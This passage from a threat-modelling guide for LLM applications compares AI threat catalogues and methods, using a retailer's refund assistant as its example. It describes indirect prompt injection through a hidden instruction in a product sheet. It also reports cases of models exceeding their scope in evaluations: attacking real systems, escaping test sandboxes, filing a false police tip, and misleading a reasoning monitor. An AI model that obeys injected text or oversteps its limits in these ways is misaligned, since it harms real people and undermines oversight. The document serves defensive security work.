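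The retailer needs a much simpler version of this. If it tested its assistant with 299 hostile emails on a copy that still had the live payment key, every successful attack would pay out real money until the daily limit was reached. The copy might also hold three months of real customer emails. The retailer should draw the test copy as a separate zone with its own dummy payment service. Before each test, a short script can try to contact the live payment provider from inside that zone and cancel the test if it connects.

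### Harm without an attacker

In the Anthropic incidents, while pursuing their assigned task, the models went beyond the systems the testers meant to include. No outsider caused this, and nobody injected a prompt or poisoned a dataset. A team that only asks who might attack each part of a diagram could easily miss this kind of harm.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had received false information about their environment. It revised that view on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also disclosed a fourth incident. Researchers had rerun the models from points in the original records with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change Claude Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.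 Claude Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. It went ahead significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which the models explained away signs that the systems were real, and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task.

Anthropic was studying its own models, although it has also given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access for a separate investigation. Both explanations give anyone diagramming a system a reason to isolate tests, and Anthropic believes isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But a team can't isolate a component whose job is to act on real systems, so the model's tendency to exceed its scope matters a great deal there.

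How often this happens depends heavily on the setting. Anthropic's first search found six such runs among 141,006, but most of the 141,006 probably never encountered a real outside system. In a similar exercise, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The cyber safeguards were off in that test too, and the task was to attack something, so neither figure predicts how an email assistant would behave.

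Milder cases from more ordinary work are more relevant to the retailer. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports models submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions on data. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one case, in which a model working on example tasks sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but nobody had thought to prohibit submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered the incident more than two months later.

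Clear instructions should reduce such cases. None of the prompts in the four security incidents stated which systems were in scope. Anthropic now recommends writing "You should not access the internet" rather than claiming that there is no access, because the claim may be false and the model may then misread what it finds. Newer models also seem to overstep less. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment. A model could solve most of these scenarios only by escaping the environment. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside it in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, which is still more than 50 scenarios. Compared with earlier models, Mythos 5.2 also more often expressed suspicion that it was being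 tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

The text a monitor reads can also mislead it. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. If the retailer uses a language model to review its logs, that model therefore needs its own box in the diagram. It should also have a separate record of payments and network connections to compare with the logs.

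To find places where a component could exceed its scope, the team can compare what each part needs with what it is technically able to do. For the email assistant, the comparison might begin like this:

| Part | What its job requires | What its access allows |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup tool | Orders belonging to one verified sender | Every order in the database |
| Refund tool | Refunds of up to €200 on existing orders | Any payment from the shop's account |
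| Mail program | Replies to the person who wrote | Email to anyone |
| Test copy | Invented orders and dummy payments | Whatever the live settings file allows |

Each difference between the columns needs either narrower access or a check in code. Suppose an honest customer mistypes her order number. A model trained to be helpful might search for similar numbers, find another customer's parcel and give her its location. The sender check in the lookup tool would prevent this, and would also stop a fraudster who asked for the same order.

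## Catalogues of AI threats and what each is good for

A diagram shows a team where its data and commands go, but not what an attacker might do with them. For that, the team can turn to a threat catalogue, a published list of attacks, weaknesses or harms. It is likely to come across seven: MITRE's ATLAS, OWASP's two top-ten lists and AI Exchange, and one each from NIST, Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They are not interchangeable, because an entry may be an attack technique, a weakness, a control or a harm.

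The email assistant example, in which a fraudster kept his jacket and got €180 back, illustrates all four. The technique was indirect prompt injection, the weakness was a refund tool that paid without checking for a return, the control is the link to the warehouse's returns record, and the harm is the lost €180. A team that has read only about the technique does not know which control to build.

| Catalogue | What one entry is | Where entries come from | Size and version | Most useful for |
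|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | An attack technique | Observed attacks, red-team demonstrations, research | 101 techniques in May 2026; release 2026.07 | Tracing an attacker's route |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | A risk, which may be an attack or a weakness | Proposals and votes by volunteers | 10; 2025 edition | A first search for threats |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | A risk in systems that can act | Expert contributors and reviewers | 10; published December 2025 | The same search, once the model has tools |
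| OWASP AI Exchange | A threat with its controls | Continuous contributions by practitioners | No fixed count or edition | Writing requirements |
| NIST AI 100-2 E2025 | A class of attack | Research literature | A taxonomy; March 2025 | Stating assumptions about the attacker |
| Google's SAIF risk map | A risk placed on a diagram of an AI system | Google's own experience | 15 risks in the original map; agents added in 2025 | Checking the diagram; dividing work with a supplier |
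| MIT AI Risk Repository | A risk or harm taken from another publication | A review of existing frameworks | 777 at launch in 2024; over 1,600 in 2025 | Setting objectives |

ATLAS changes fastest. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that it now has monthly releases. The data file behind the website, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), is version 2026.07, although its header gives 27 May as the last modification date.

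The LLM list and the NIST taxonomy change more slowly. Farinha used the 2025 edition of each in work he finished in autumn 2026. Neither is among the five sources he names as having new versions by then, which suggests that both editions were still current, but he gives those five only as examples. The AI Exchange has no editions, so a team that takes a control from it should note the date.

### Attack techniques and classes of attack

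ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders break into computer networks. ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting in or stealing passwords. Of its 16 tactics, 14 have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it.

This structure is good for following an attack from start to finish. A fraudster might first read the retailer's technical blog to learn which model its assistant uses (reconnaissance). He could then open his own account with the supplier and rehearse hostile emails on the same model (attack staging) before writing to the retailer. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of the staging offline, which makes it hard to prevent. The retailer should therefore concentrate on the later steps, where the attack has to pass through its own code.

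MITRE also labels each technique with its maturity and the kinds of system it applies to, such as predictive, generative or agentic AI. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines maturity as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. "Feasible" techniques have worked in research, "demonstrated" ones in a realistic exercise, and "realized" ones in a real attack. A team short of time could start with the realized techniques, though attackers can also learn techniques from the research.

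The catalogue grew by about half in eight months. MITRE counted 66 techniques in September 2025. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's changelog, gives 84 for November, and *mitre atlas*, an independent index of the May 2026 data, gives 101. Published totals can differ by more than this growth because some include sub-techniques, which are variants of a technique. The November release had 56 sub-techniques, so its total can be given as 84 or 140.

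Much of the recent growth concerns agents. Akamai's *What Is MITRE ATLAS and How Do Security Teams Use It?* lists stealing credentials through an agent's tools as a 2026 addition. It also describes "AI Agent Clickbait", in which an attacker designs a web page or document to manipulate an agent's decisions. Cunningham and Dotter credit 16 organisations with contributing to the latest phase of work, which produced more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Five of the 16 are banks, and nearly all are large. These organisations have more security staff than the retailer and probably notice different attacks.

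NIST AI 100-2 classifies attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can control. An attacker might control some of the training data, for instance, or only the documents that a system reads while it runs. This classification is useful for wording requirements about attacks. The retailer could write that its attacker "can edit a manufacturer's product sheet but cannot see the system prompt", and a tester would know where to start.

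In the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) praise the NIST taxonomy's consistent definitions and its outlines of countermeasures, but find that it offers less help with putting those countermeasures into practice. They also point out that NIST does not claim the taxonomy is exhaustive.

### Ranked lists of risks

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is short enough to read in one meeting. The 2025 edition has these entries:

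1. Prompt injection
2. Disclosure of sensitive information
3. Supply chain flaws
4. Poisoned data and models
5. Improper handling of the model's output
6. Excessive agency
7. Leakage of the system prompt
8. Weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numbers a system uses to find relevant documents)
9. Misinformation
10. Unbounded consumption

The list mixes attacks, such as prompt injection, with weaknesses, such as excessive agency. Excessive agency means that the designer has given a model more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires. A team benefits from seeing both, although a strict taxonomy would separate them. In the email assistant example, prompt injection starts the attack, and excessive agency allows it to cause a financial loss.

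The Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers threats to systems that plan and act, including hijacked goals, misuse of tools, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, and failures that cascade from one agent to the next. The entry on exploiting people's trust in an agent is easy to underrate. An employee who has read 200 of an agent's sensible drafts in a row may well approve the next one without noticing that it includes a promise of a refund.

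The two lists overlap, since a hijacked goal often results from prompt injection. The retailer needs both, but it could reasonably use only the LLM list if it removed the refund and lookup tools and had staff send every reply.

### Controls, locations and harms

The OWASP AI Exchange gives much more advice on prevention than a top-ten entry does. It sorts threats by whether they arise through use of the model, during development, or through ordinary attacks on the running system, and it links each threat to controls. For instance, its pages on development supply the checksum control for model weights. A team can often turn such a control into a requirement by adding a number and a test. The Exchange is long, so it works better for looking up a threat the team has already found.

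Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) risk map places each risk on a diagram of an AI system. It shows where the risk enters, where it becomes visible, where it can be reduced, and whether the company that creates the model or the one that uses it is responsible for reducing it. Data poisoning, for example, enters with the data but may become visible only in the model's answers. The retailer could compare the map with its own diagram to find missing parts, then use the division of responsibilities as an agenda for talks with the supplier. Google has since passed the map's data to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, for further development.

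The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of risks that researchers extracted from other publications and classified by cause and domain. Privacy and security form one of the seven domains, and the others include discrimination, misinformation, and harm from relying too much on a system. The database has fewer distinct risks than entries, because the same risk appears once for each publication that mentions it. Browsing it for an hour before the retailer sets its objectives might raise questions that a security team would miss, such as whether customers will take the assistant's account of their legal rights as final.

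### One hidden instruction in four catalogues

In the email assistant example, suppose someone adds a hidden line to a manufacturer's product sheet for a kettle, instructing the assistant to refund any order that includes it. The assistant retrieves the sheet when a customer asks how to descale her kettle. All four catalogues below include this kind of indirect prompt injection, but a designer would learn different things from each.

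| Catalogue | What a designer learns | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Hostile prompts can arrive from databases and websites, hidden from the user; injection can be the first step of a longer attack | Who is able to edit the document; which control to build |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | A worked scenario with an altered document; measures such as least privilege, human approval and marking external content | How much each measure helps; which to do first |
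| NIST AI 100-2 | The attacker needs control of a resource that the model reads; designers should assume that injection can succeed | A checklist; where the check belongs in a diagram |
| Google's SAIF risk map | Where the risk enters and becomes visible; who should act | In the prompt injection entry, limits on what tools may do |

ATLAS lists the attack as AML.T0051.001. This entry, MITRE's *Indirect*, describes injected text or multimedia that the model takes in through "a separate data channel", which the attacker uses to gain a foothold in the system or to target its user. The parent entry, MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection*, adds that an attacker may use an injection to issue privileged commands, which is the retailer's problem. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, defines none of the artefacts it would need to link indirect injection to countermeasures.

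The maturity label can also mislead. PromptRiskDB's third-party copies of the ATLAS entries rate *Indirect* as demonstrated and its parent, prompt injection, as realised. If the copies are up to date, a team that filtered ATLAS for realised techniques would see the general entry but miss the indirect form, which threatens the email assistant most. The mitigations copied with the parent entry include logging, which would help the retailer find the kettle refunds afterwards but would not prevent them.

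Google's original map can mislead designers in a similar way. It lists input and output controls and adversarial training and testing under prompt injection, but puts tool permissions under a separate risk, rogue actions. This is logical, since a model can misuse a tool without any injection, but a designer who looked up only prompt injection could spend months on filters without restricting the refund tool's permissions.

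OWASP's entry is probably the best place for the retailer to start, because it describes both the scenario and the relevant measures. Since NIST advises assuming that injection can succeed, the team should then build the checks at boundary C before any filter. The team has to get local facts, such as that 60 employees can edit the store, from its own diagram, because no catalogue can include them.

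### Cisco's comparison

Chang and colleagues compared existing catalogues with their own new one, Cisco's framework, which has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. Cisco also publishes separate lists of 22 supply chain threats and 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools. In the comparison, "industry" means guidelines from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google taken together, and "multi-modal" means covering images, audio and video as well as text.

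| Catalogue | Content safety | AI security | Lifecycle scope | Multi-agent and tools | Multi-modal | Supply chain | Unified integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | No | Yes | Partial | No | No | Partial | No |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Partial | Partial | Yes | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| OWASP | No | Yes | Partial | Partial | No | Partial | No |
| Industry | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | No |
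| Cisco | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Cisco, which sells AI security products, compares its own framework with rivals on seven dimensions that it chose, and gives its own full marks on all of them. Chang and colleagues call the framework "the most comprehensive AI threat taxonomy to date". They explain the grades in an appendix but give no scoring rule that would let someone else repeat the grading.

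Several grades look too harsh. ATLAS gets a "No" for agents and tools, although MITRE had added techniques for agentic AI in September 2025, three months before Cisco's paper. It also gets a "No" for multi-modal threats, although its entry on indirect injection mentions multimedia. OWASP gets a "No" for content safety in the table but "limited" coverage in the appendix, and its LLM list has an entry on misinformation. In the appendix, Cisco also criticizes ATLAS for not prescribing controls. Following ATLAS is indeed voluntary, but MITRE's September 2025 release included 26 mitigations.

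Cisco's own catalogue is also inconsistent. Objective OB-005 is called "System Manipulation" in the body of the paper and "Persistence" in the list at the end. A team that cites Cisco's codes should copy the name along with the number.

The conclusion that each older catalogue covers only part of the field still holds without the disputed grades. Cisco's framework is also useful for its detail on tools. In one scenario, an attacker registers a tool under the same name as a legitimate database tool, but with a higher priority, so that agents send him their queries. Another entry, knowledge base poisoning, fits the retailer's altered returns policy well, but Cisco puts it under training data poisoning, where a company that doesn't train models might not look.

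### Frequency, delay and harm without an attacker

OWASP's lists summarise expert judgement, although their numbering encourages people to treat them as measured rankings. For the first LLM list, in 2023, contributors wrote up 43 candidate threats and voted in rounds to reduce them to ten. Their judgement is useful because they work on AI security every day, but votes can't establish whether prompt injection happens more often than misinformation, or by how much. The order is also a poor guide to the risks of a particular system. Unbounded consumption is last on the list, but it could be the first attack the retailer experiences, because sending huge attachments takes no skill.

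Reported cases have a different bias, because a catalogue can only include attacks that someone noticed and disclosed. ATLAS draws on observed attacks and red-team demonstrations, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS™*. Suppose 200 shops lose money to injected refund requests and 5% of them report it, while 20 companies have a model stolen and all of them report it. The catalogue could include only 10 injections and 20 thefts, although injection was ten times as common. Membership inference is probably even less visible, since the victim's system keeps working normally.

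Catalogues built from known attacks also lag behind new designs. Companies had been connecting language models to other software since 2023, but MITRE did not add the tactic of lateral movement, in which an attacker moves from one system to others around it, until October 2025. MITRE notes in that entry that agents are attractive targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. Monthly releases shorten the time between a report and an entry, but somebody still has to discover and report the attack first.

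Even the much older ATT&CK seems to have this problem. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) describes how Anthropic mapped the activity of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity onto ATT&CK. Anthropic concluded that the framework did not fully capture what makes attackers who use AI dangerous. Those attackers were using AI rather than attacking it, so the result applies to ATLAS only by analogy. It also suggests that counting entries is a poor way to judge danger, because the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

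Harm without an attacker fits badly into a catalogue of attacks. MITRE defines every ATLAS tactic by something "the adversary" is doing, so the tactics don't cover a model that exceeds its scope while trying to help, as happened in Anthropic's evaluations. OWASP's entry on rogue agents and Google's on rogue actions come closer to covering this case.

Lists of harms have the opposite weakness. The retailer might learn from the MIT repository that exposing personal information can endanger people, but not that the lookup tool can read every order. A security list covers the tool but includes little about the danger to a customer hiding from a violent former partner. Combining the two kinds of list takes work because their entries share no identifiers.

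Cisco's attempt to combine attacks and harms only partly succeeds, because it places 25 kinds of harmful content under a single technique, "Harmful Content", and a team still has to work out which attack could lead to which harm. Chang and colleagues suggest testing the combinations, for example whether each way of getting a model to break its safety rules can produce each kind of content. That is a good idea for a general chatbot, but 25 categories that include terrorism and animal abuse are far more than a refund assistant needs.

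### What a shared vocabulary is worth

Defenders of catalogues usually argue that a common vocabulary helps even if it is incomplete. If a tester reports "AML.T0051.001 through the document store", the retailer's developers, its supplier and next year's auditor can all look up the same description. Without a common vocabulary, they might variously call the fault a "jailbreak", "poisoning" or "a prompt problem", and the retailer could pay for three fixes to one fault. Chang and colleagues add that companies could exchange warnings about AI attacks through the formats they already use for other threats. Researchers can also use the OWASP list to compare methods, or build scoring schemes on ATLAS.

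This defence works as long as each identifier keeps the same meaning. But LLM07 was insecure plugin design in OWASP's 2023 list and is system prompt leakage in the 2025 edition. A report or contract should therefore give the edition with the number, as with OWASP's verification standard.

Some evidence also suggests that gaps in a catalogue matter less than they appear to. Farinha compared 404 items from five AI sources, including ATLAS, the LLM list and NIST AI 100-2, with his model of ordinary software security work. An automatic comparison of wording linked 66.1% of them to something in the model, short of his 70% target. He then reviewed the other 137 with the help of several language models and concluded that they could all fit under existing practices. If he is right, the same few controls address many differently named attacks, and a team that has limited its tools' permissions has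 some protection against attacks that nobody has listed yet.

The evidence is fairly weak. Farinha was testing his own model, and his work has had no independent review. In a spot check, he judged 63% of the automatic links to security objectives wrong. A broad category can also include an attack without helping anyone stop it. But the idea fits the kettle example, where the returns check would block most of the false refunds whichever catalogue described the attack, or even if none did.

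The argument that catalogues provide a shared vocabulary does not support a claim of completeness. A team that says "We checked all ten OWASP risks" is describing what it has read. If a supplier offers that sentence as proof of security, the buyer should ask what the team found at each boundary, and what it found that was not on the list.

### Choosing a minimal set

Most teams need only the Top 10 for LLM Applications to start, plus the agentic list if the model can do more than return text. The team should look up controls in the AI Exchange for the threats it finds, and use ATLAS to trace the two or three that would do the most harm. A company that trains or fine-tunes a model should add NIST AI 100-2. A team whose system deals with the public should spend an hour with the MIT repository before setting its objectives. After that, a team should use another catalogue only if a trial reading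 changes a requirement.

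## Methods for finding threats, and how much they find

A catalogue lists the attacks that exist, but a team still has to work out which of them apply to its own system. A step-by-step method helps it do this without skipping components that seem uninteresting. STRIDE is the usual starting point, and several research groups have adapted it for AI or proposed alternatives. Few people have tested how much any of these methods finds. The small tests so far suggest that the AI methods are fairly good at finding attacks on a model's inputs and data, but poor at finding threats that come from how the parts of a system fit together.

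### Plain STRIDE, element by element

Each STRIDE threat type violates a property that the team wants the system to have. *Cyber Risk Propagation and Optimal Selection of Cybersecurity Controls* pairs spoofing with authenticity, tampering with integrity, repudiation with non-repudiability (nobody can deny what they did), information disclosure with confidentiality, denial of service with availability, and elevation of privilege with authorisation. Analysts who can't think of a way to tamper with some data will often find it easier to ask how the data might become incorrect.

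Some types make no sense for some elements. A data store can't pretend to be someone else, for example. Analysts therefore commonly use a chart like this one:

| Element | Types to check |
|---|---|
| External entity | Spoofing, repudiation |
| Process | All six |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service; also repudiation if it holds logs |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |

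The analyst then works through the diagram:

1. Pick an element and look up its types in the chart.
2. For each type, write down who could do it, how, and what would follow, or record why it is implausible.
3. Check whether an existing measure already deals with the threat.
4. Turn each remaining threat into a requirement or enter it in the risk register, then go on to the next element.

In the email assistant example, flow 8 is the payment instruction from the refund tool to the payment provider. Tampering would mean someone changes the amount in transit, and information disclosure would mean someone reads the payment details. Denial of service would mean the tool can't reach the provider and refunds pile up. An encrypted connection protects against tampering and disclosure. To handle an outage, the retailer needs a queue that retries refunds later without paying any of them twice.

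Working through the chart is slow. For the business system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied, it produces at least 166 checks, including 81 for the system's 27 data flows. At three minutes each, the checks would take more than eight hours. The researchers also cite an earlier study of STRIDE, which concluded that it is relatively time-consuming and that analysts using it tend to miss threats.

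Software can produce a first list of threats. *Vulnerabilities of the Open Platform Communication Unified Architecture Protocol* reports that Microsoft's threat modelling tool generated 88 threats for an industrial equipment protocol, and summarises the 30 main ones. According to *ThreatForest* (2026), OWASP's open-source Threat Dragon suggests ready-made STRIDE threats based on the type of element and on flows that cross a trust boundary. The analyst still has to decide whether each suggestion applies.

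For an AI component, the chart has a more serious weakness, which is that an analyst can follow it faithfully and never write down prompt injection. Flow 5 in the example carries the assembled prompt to the supplier, so the analyst checks it for tampering, disclosure and denial of service. She finds nothing alarming because the connection is encrypted and the supplier is reliable. The fraudster's hidden instruction is in that flow, but it got there without anyone tampering with the flow.

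### Methods made for AI

*STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) proposes that a team start from its assets and the ways they can fail. The extended version, *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022), groups the assets of a machine learning project into data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts, then applies failure mode and effects analysis. The team lists each asset's purpose and the other assets it depends on, identifies defects that would stop it from working properly, along with their causes and effects, and then matches each failure to a STRIDE threat type.

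Different people do different steps. For instance, asset owners describe the functions and security analysts do the matching. Mauri and Damiani also supply questions for the discussion, such as "What must the asset not do?" and "What has gone wrong with this asset in the past?" The method covers failures that come from the design itself as well as those an attacker causes, so it is one of the few that can find harm without an attacker.

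The AI-as-a-Service framework by Gülen and colleagues (2024) also starts from assets. According to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, a team using it draws an ordinary data flow diagram, sorts the assets into data, model, environment and process, and looks up a list of STRIDE threats and possible countermeasures for each group.

*ADMIn*, by Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, starts from attacks instead. They argue that asset-based methods are useful for developers and vendors but may not be the best choice for organisations that only use AI software. Their diagram shows ten steps in building and running AI software, from gathering requirements to monitoring the deployed model. A team using the method removes the steps that don't apply and checks the rest against nine types of attack on data, models or inputs. Prompt injection is one of the four input attacks. The retailer could remove most of the steps because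 its supplier trained the model, but it would have very little left to analyse. The diagram includes a step for making decisions from the model's output, but no tools, retrieved documents or payment keys.

*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a web tool that automates much of the lookup. The user chooses an objective and draws the system from a set of 72 shapes, each representing a kind of AI asset. The tool extracts the assets from the diagram and searches databases built from ATLAS, the OWASP AI Exchange and a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency. The user picks the relevant threats, and the tool suggests controls. In an optional last step, it estimates losses.

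Von der Assen and colleagues tested the tool on a platform for sharing clinical data. Four experts had already found 44 threats to the platform by hand. Seven people with no stated cybersecurity knowledge then used the tool, and the experts judged that four of the seven had found every relevant threat. These four were two data scientists, a software graduate and a pharmacist who reported little or no understanding of AI. This is encouraging, but the participants were choosing from the tool's database of 96 threats, which included all 44 on the experts' list. Von der Assen and colleagues don't report how many irrelevant threats the participants also chose.

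A second trial shows a risk in narrowing the search. A law firm wanted a language model to draft objection letters, and its main concern was the confidentiality of customer data. The tool found ten assets and showed the four related to confidentiality. The firm's architect set aside one of these, the case files, because they came from a third party and were not critical to the company. He ended up with three threats: leaks through the prompt, sensitive data in the output, and theft from the customer database. Prompt injection was not among them. Yet the case files are an obvious place for an attacker to hide instructions, even if they matter little to the firm, because outsiders write them and the model will read them.

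MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025, is meant for systems of agents. It divides a system into seven layers, including the foundation model, data operations, the agent framework, and the ecosystem in which agents interact with users and each other. The team lists threats in each layer and then looks for attacks that cross layers. In the kettle example, the product sheet belongs to data operations and the refund tool to the agent framework, so the search across layers is the step most likely to connect them. None of the tests described below included MAESTRO.

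### Another method called STRIDE-AI

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, use the same name for a different method. They don't analyse failures of assets. They give each STRIDE type a new meaning for AI:

| STRIDE type | New meaning |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonating a model's service |
| Tampering | Poisoning data or models |
| Repudiation | Losing track of where an output came from |
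| Information disclosure | Model inversion |
| Denial of service | Exhausting computing resources |
| Elevation of privilege | Getting past the model's safety training |

A team should add these meanings to the old ones, not replace the old ones with them. If information disclosure meant only model inversion, the retailer's list would omit a lookup tool that returns another customer's address. If elevation of privilege meant only a bypass of safety training, the list would omit a €180 refund that the model requested without breaking any safety rule.

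Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried the method on a test chatbot that answered product questions and read customer emails. They sent it 50 hostile prompts, three times each, and 80% of the attacks succeeded. After they stripped markup from retrieved documents and put markers around the emails, 15% succeeded. Some of the figures must be rounded, since 30 attempts per category can't give exactly 85%. The experiment tested the two fixes on only one small model and one set of prompts. It provides little evidence of how many threats the method finds, because Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz did not compare its threat list with anything.

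### A threat list for two parts of the email assistant

Suppose the retailer applies Mauri and Damiani's 2021 method to its document store and its refund tool. The store's function is to supply approved text about products and policies, and it must not give instructions. The refund tool's function is to pay only valid claims. In the dependency step, the team notes that the tool acts on the model's requests, which depend partly on text from the store. The team then asks how each part could fail.

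| Part | Failure | STRIDE type | Would plain STRIDE find it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store | An employee changes "30 days" to "365 days" in the returns policy | Tampering | Yes | Use only approved versions |
| Store | A manufacturer's product sheet contains a hidden instruction to refund the order | Elevation of privilege, at the refund tool | Probably not | Show the policy owner the plain text that the model will read; check for a return before paying |
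| Store | Last year's returns policy is still in use | None | No | Make approvals expire after 12 months |
| Store | The store is offline, and the model invents a policy | Denial of service | Only the outage | Pass the email to staff without a draft |
| Refund tool | Someone copies the payment key and pays himself | Spoofing | Yes | Have the provider limit the key to refunds on original cards |
| Refund tool | Ten false claims use up the €2,000 limit by 9 a.m., and honest customers have to wait | Denial of service | Perhaps | Alert the finance manager at €1,000 |
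| Refund tool | A confirmation gets lost, and the program sends the same request again | None | No | Give each refund a number and refuse duplicates |

Plain STRIDE can miss the threat from the product sheet even when the analyst examines both the store and the refund tool. The manufacturer has permission to upload product sheets, so the upload doesn't count as tampering, which STRIDE defines as a change without permission. Nor is the refund request an elevation of privilege, which means using powers one doesn't have, because the assistant's program is entitled to request refunds. The threat appears only when someone follows the dependency between the two parts.

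An analyst who already knew about prompt injection would probably find this threat with plain STRIDE, but she might classify it as tampering with the document store. She would then naturally respond by letting fewer people edit documents. That would help a little, but the refund tool could still issue refunds for kettles that nobody had returned.

STRIDE has no category for the stale policy or the duplicate refund because neither involves an attacker, but the retailer should keep both on the list.

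### Three methods on one company's email system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues made the most direct comparison of AI methods in July 2026. Their literature search returned 337 papers, which they reduced to eight methods. They then applied three, the AI-as-a-Service framework, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI, to the company's email-processing system. They limited the analysis to the parts that use a language model, together with the data flowing in and out. (They describe three of the ten processes as LLM-assisted but analyse four.)

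The resulting threats were checked against the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. Nine of the ten categories applied to the system, all except weaknesses in vectors and embeddings.

| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoned data and models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
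| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain flaws | No | No | No |
| Improper handling of output | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| Leakage of the system prompt | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| **Categories covered** | **3 of 9** | **4 of 9** | **4 of 9** |

So even a team that used all three methods would have covered only four of the nine categories. The difference between three and four is less certain, because the AI-as-a-Service framework includes evasion attacks, which also work through the input, and a more generous reader could have counted these as prompt injection. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues deliberately left a category blank when the match was unclear.

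An analyst can find poisoning or a flood of huge attachments by looking at one process or flow at a time, but the five missing categories probably all require more information than that. Excessive agency depends on what a model can read together with what it can do, and misinformation matters only if someone downstream believes it. To find a supply chain flaw, the analyst has to know what a component is made of, which a data flow diagram doesn't show. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues therefore want future methods to include suppliers' components and to trace where flawed output goes, who is supposed to check it, and who might rely on it too much.

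Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods on a six-point scale for seven qualities, such as usefulness, effort and how well the method would fit into their work. ThreatFinderAI had the highest average for every quality, and did especially well on finding threats specific to generative AI and on effort. ADMIn scored lower than both other methods on four qualities, including whether it identified important threats and whether it led to clear countermeasures. One likely reason is that much of ADMIn concerns attacks on models, and the company uses a supplier's model, even though ADMIn's designers had customers of AI software in mind.

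All three methods got their lowest ratings for finding threats that involve people as well as technology. The developers consistently named prompt injection, data poisoning and disclosure of sensitive information as the most valuable threats, and one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". They said they would need templates or checklists, a short training session and a connection to their existing ticketing system before adopting such a method.

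The study has limits, most of which Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues acknowledge. It covers one system. The developers rated the methods without using them, after reading a report on the results, so their scores for effort are guesses about someone else's work. Matching threats to OWASP categories took judgement. A "yes" in the table means only that a method produced at least one threat in that category. The method may have missed others, and an attack might not have worked. The study did not compare the methods with a plain STRIDE analysis, so it can't show how much the AI methods add.

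### Tools that draft the threat model

Most of these methods take hours of work, so researchers have tried using a language model to write the first draft. *LLMs in DevSecOps* (2026) reviews 21 studies of language models in secure development, only three of which concern threat modelling at the planning stage.

In *ThreMoLIA*, Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) designed a tool that drafts threat models for applications containing a language model. It collects design documents, diagrams and earlier threat models, retrieves the relevant passages, and gives them to a language model with instructions for finding threats. It then checks the format and consistency of the result and gives the team a quality score. These checks are difficult to design because, as the paper points out, there is no agreed way to measure how good a threat model is. In a modest first trial, ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo responded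 to a vague request with questions about whether to model the whole system or one component, and which catalogue to use.

A later test, reported in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026), produced much better results. It used two applications deliberately built with known flaws for training. One is a cloud application with 7 vulnerabilities, and the other is an imitation bank with 63, including 10 in an AI customer support feature. ThreMoLIA, now running on GPT-5, and Microsoft's threat modelling tool both received the diagrams and descriptions but not the lists of flaws. An expert counted a vulnerability as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it possible.

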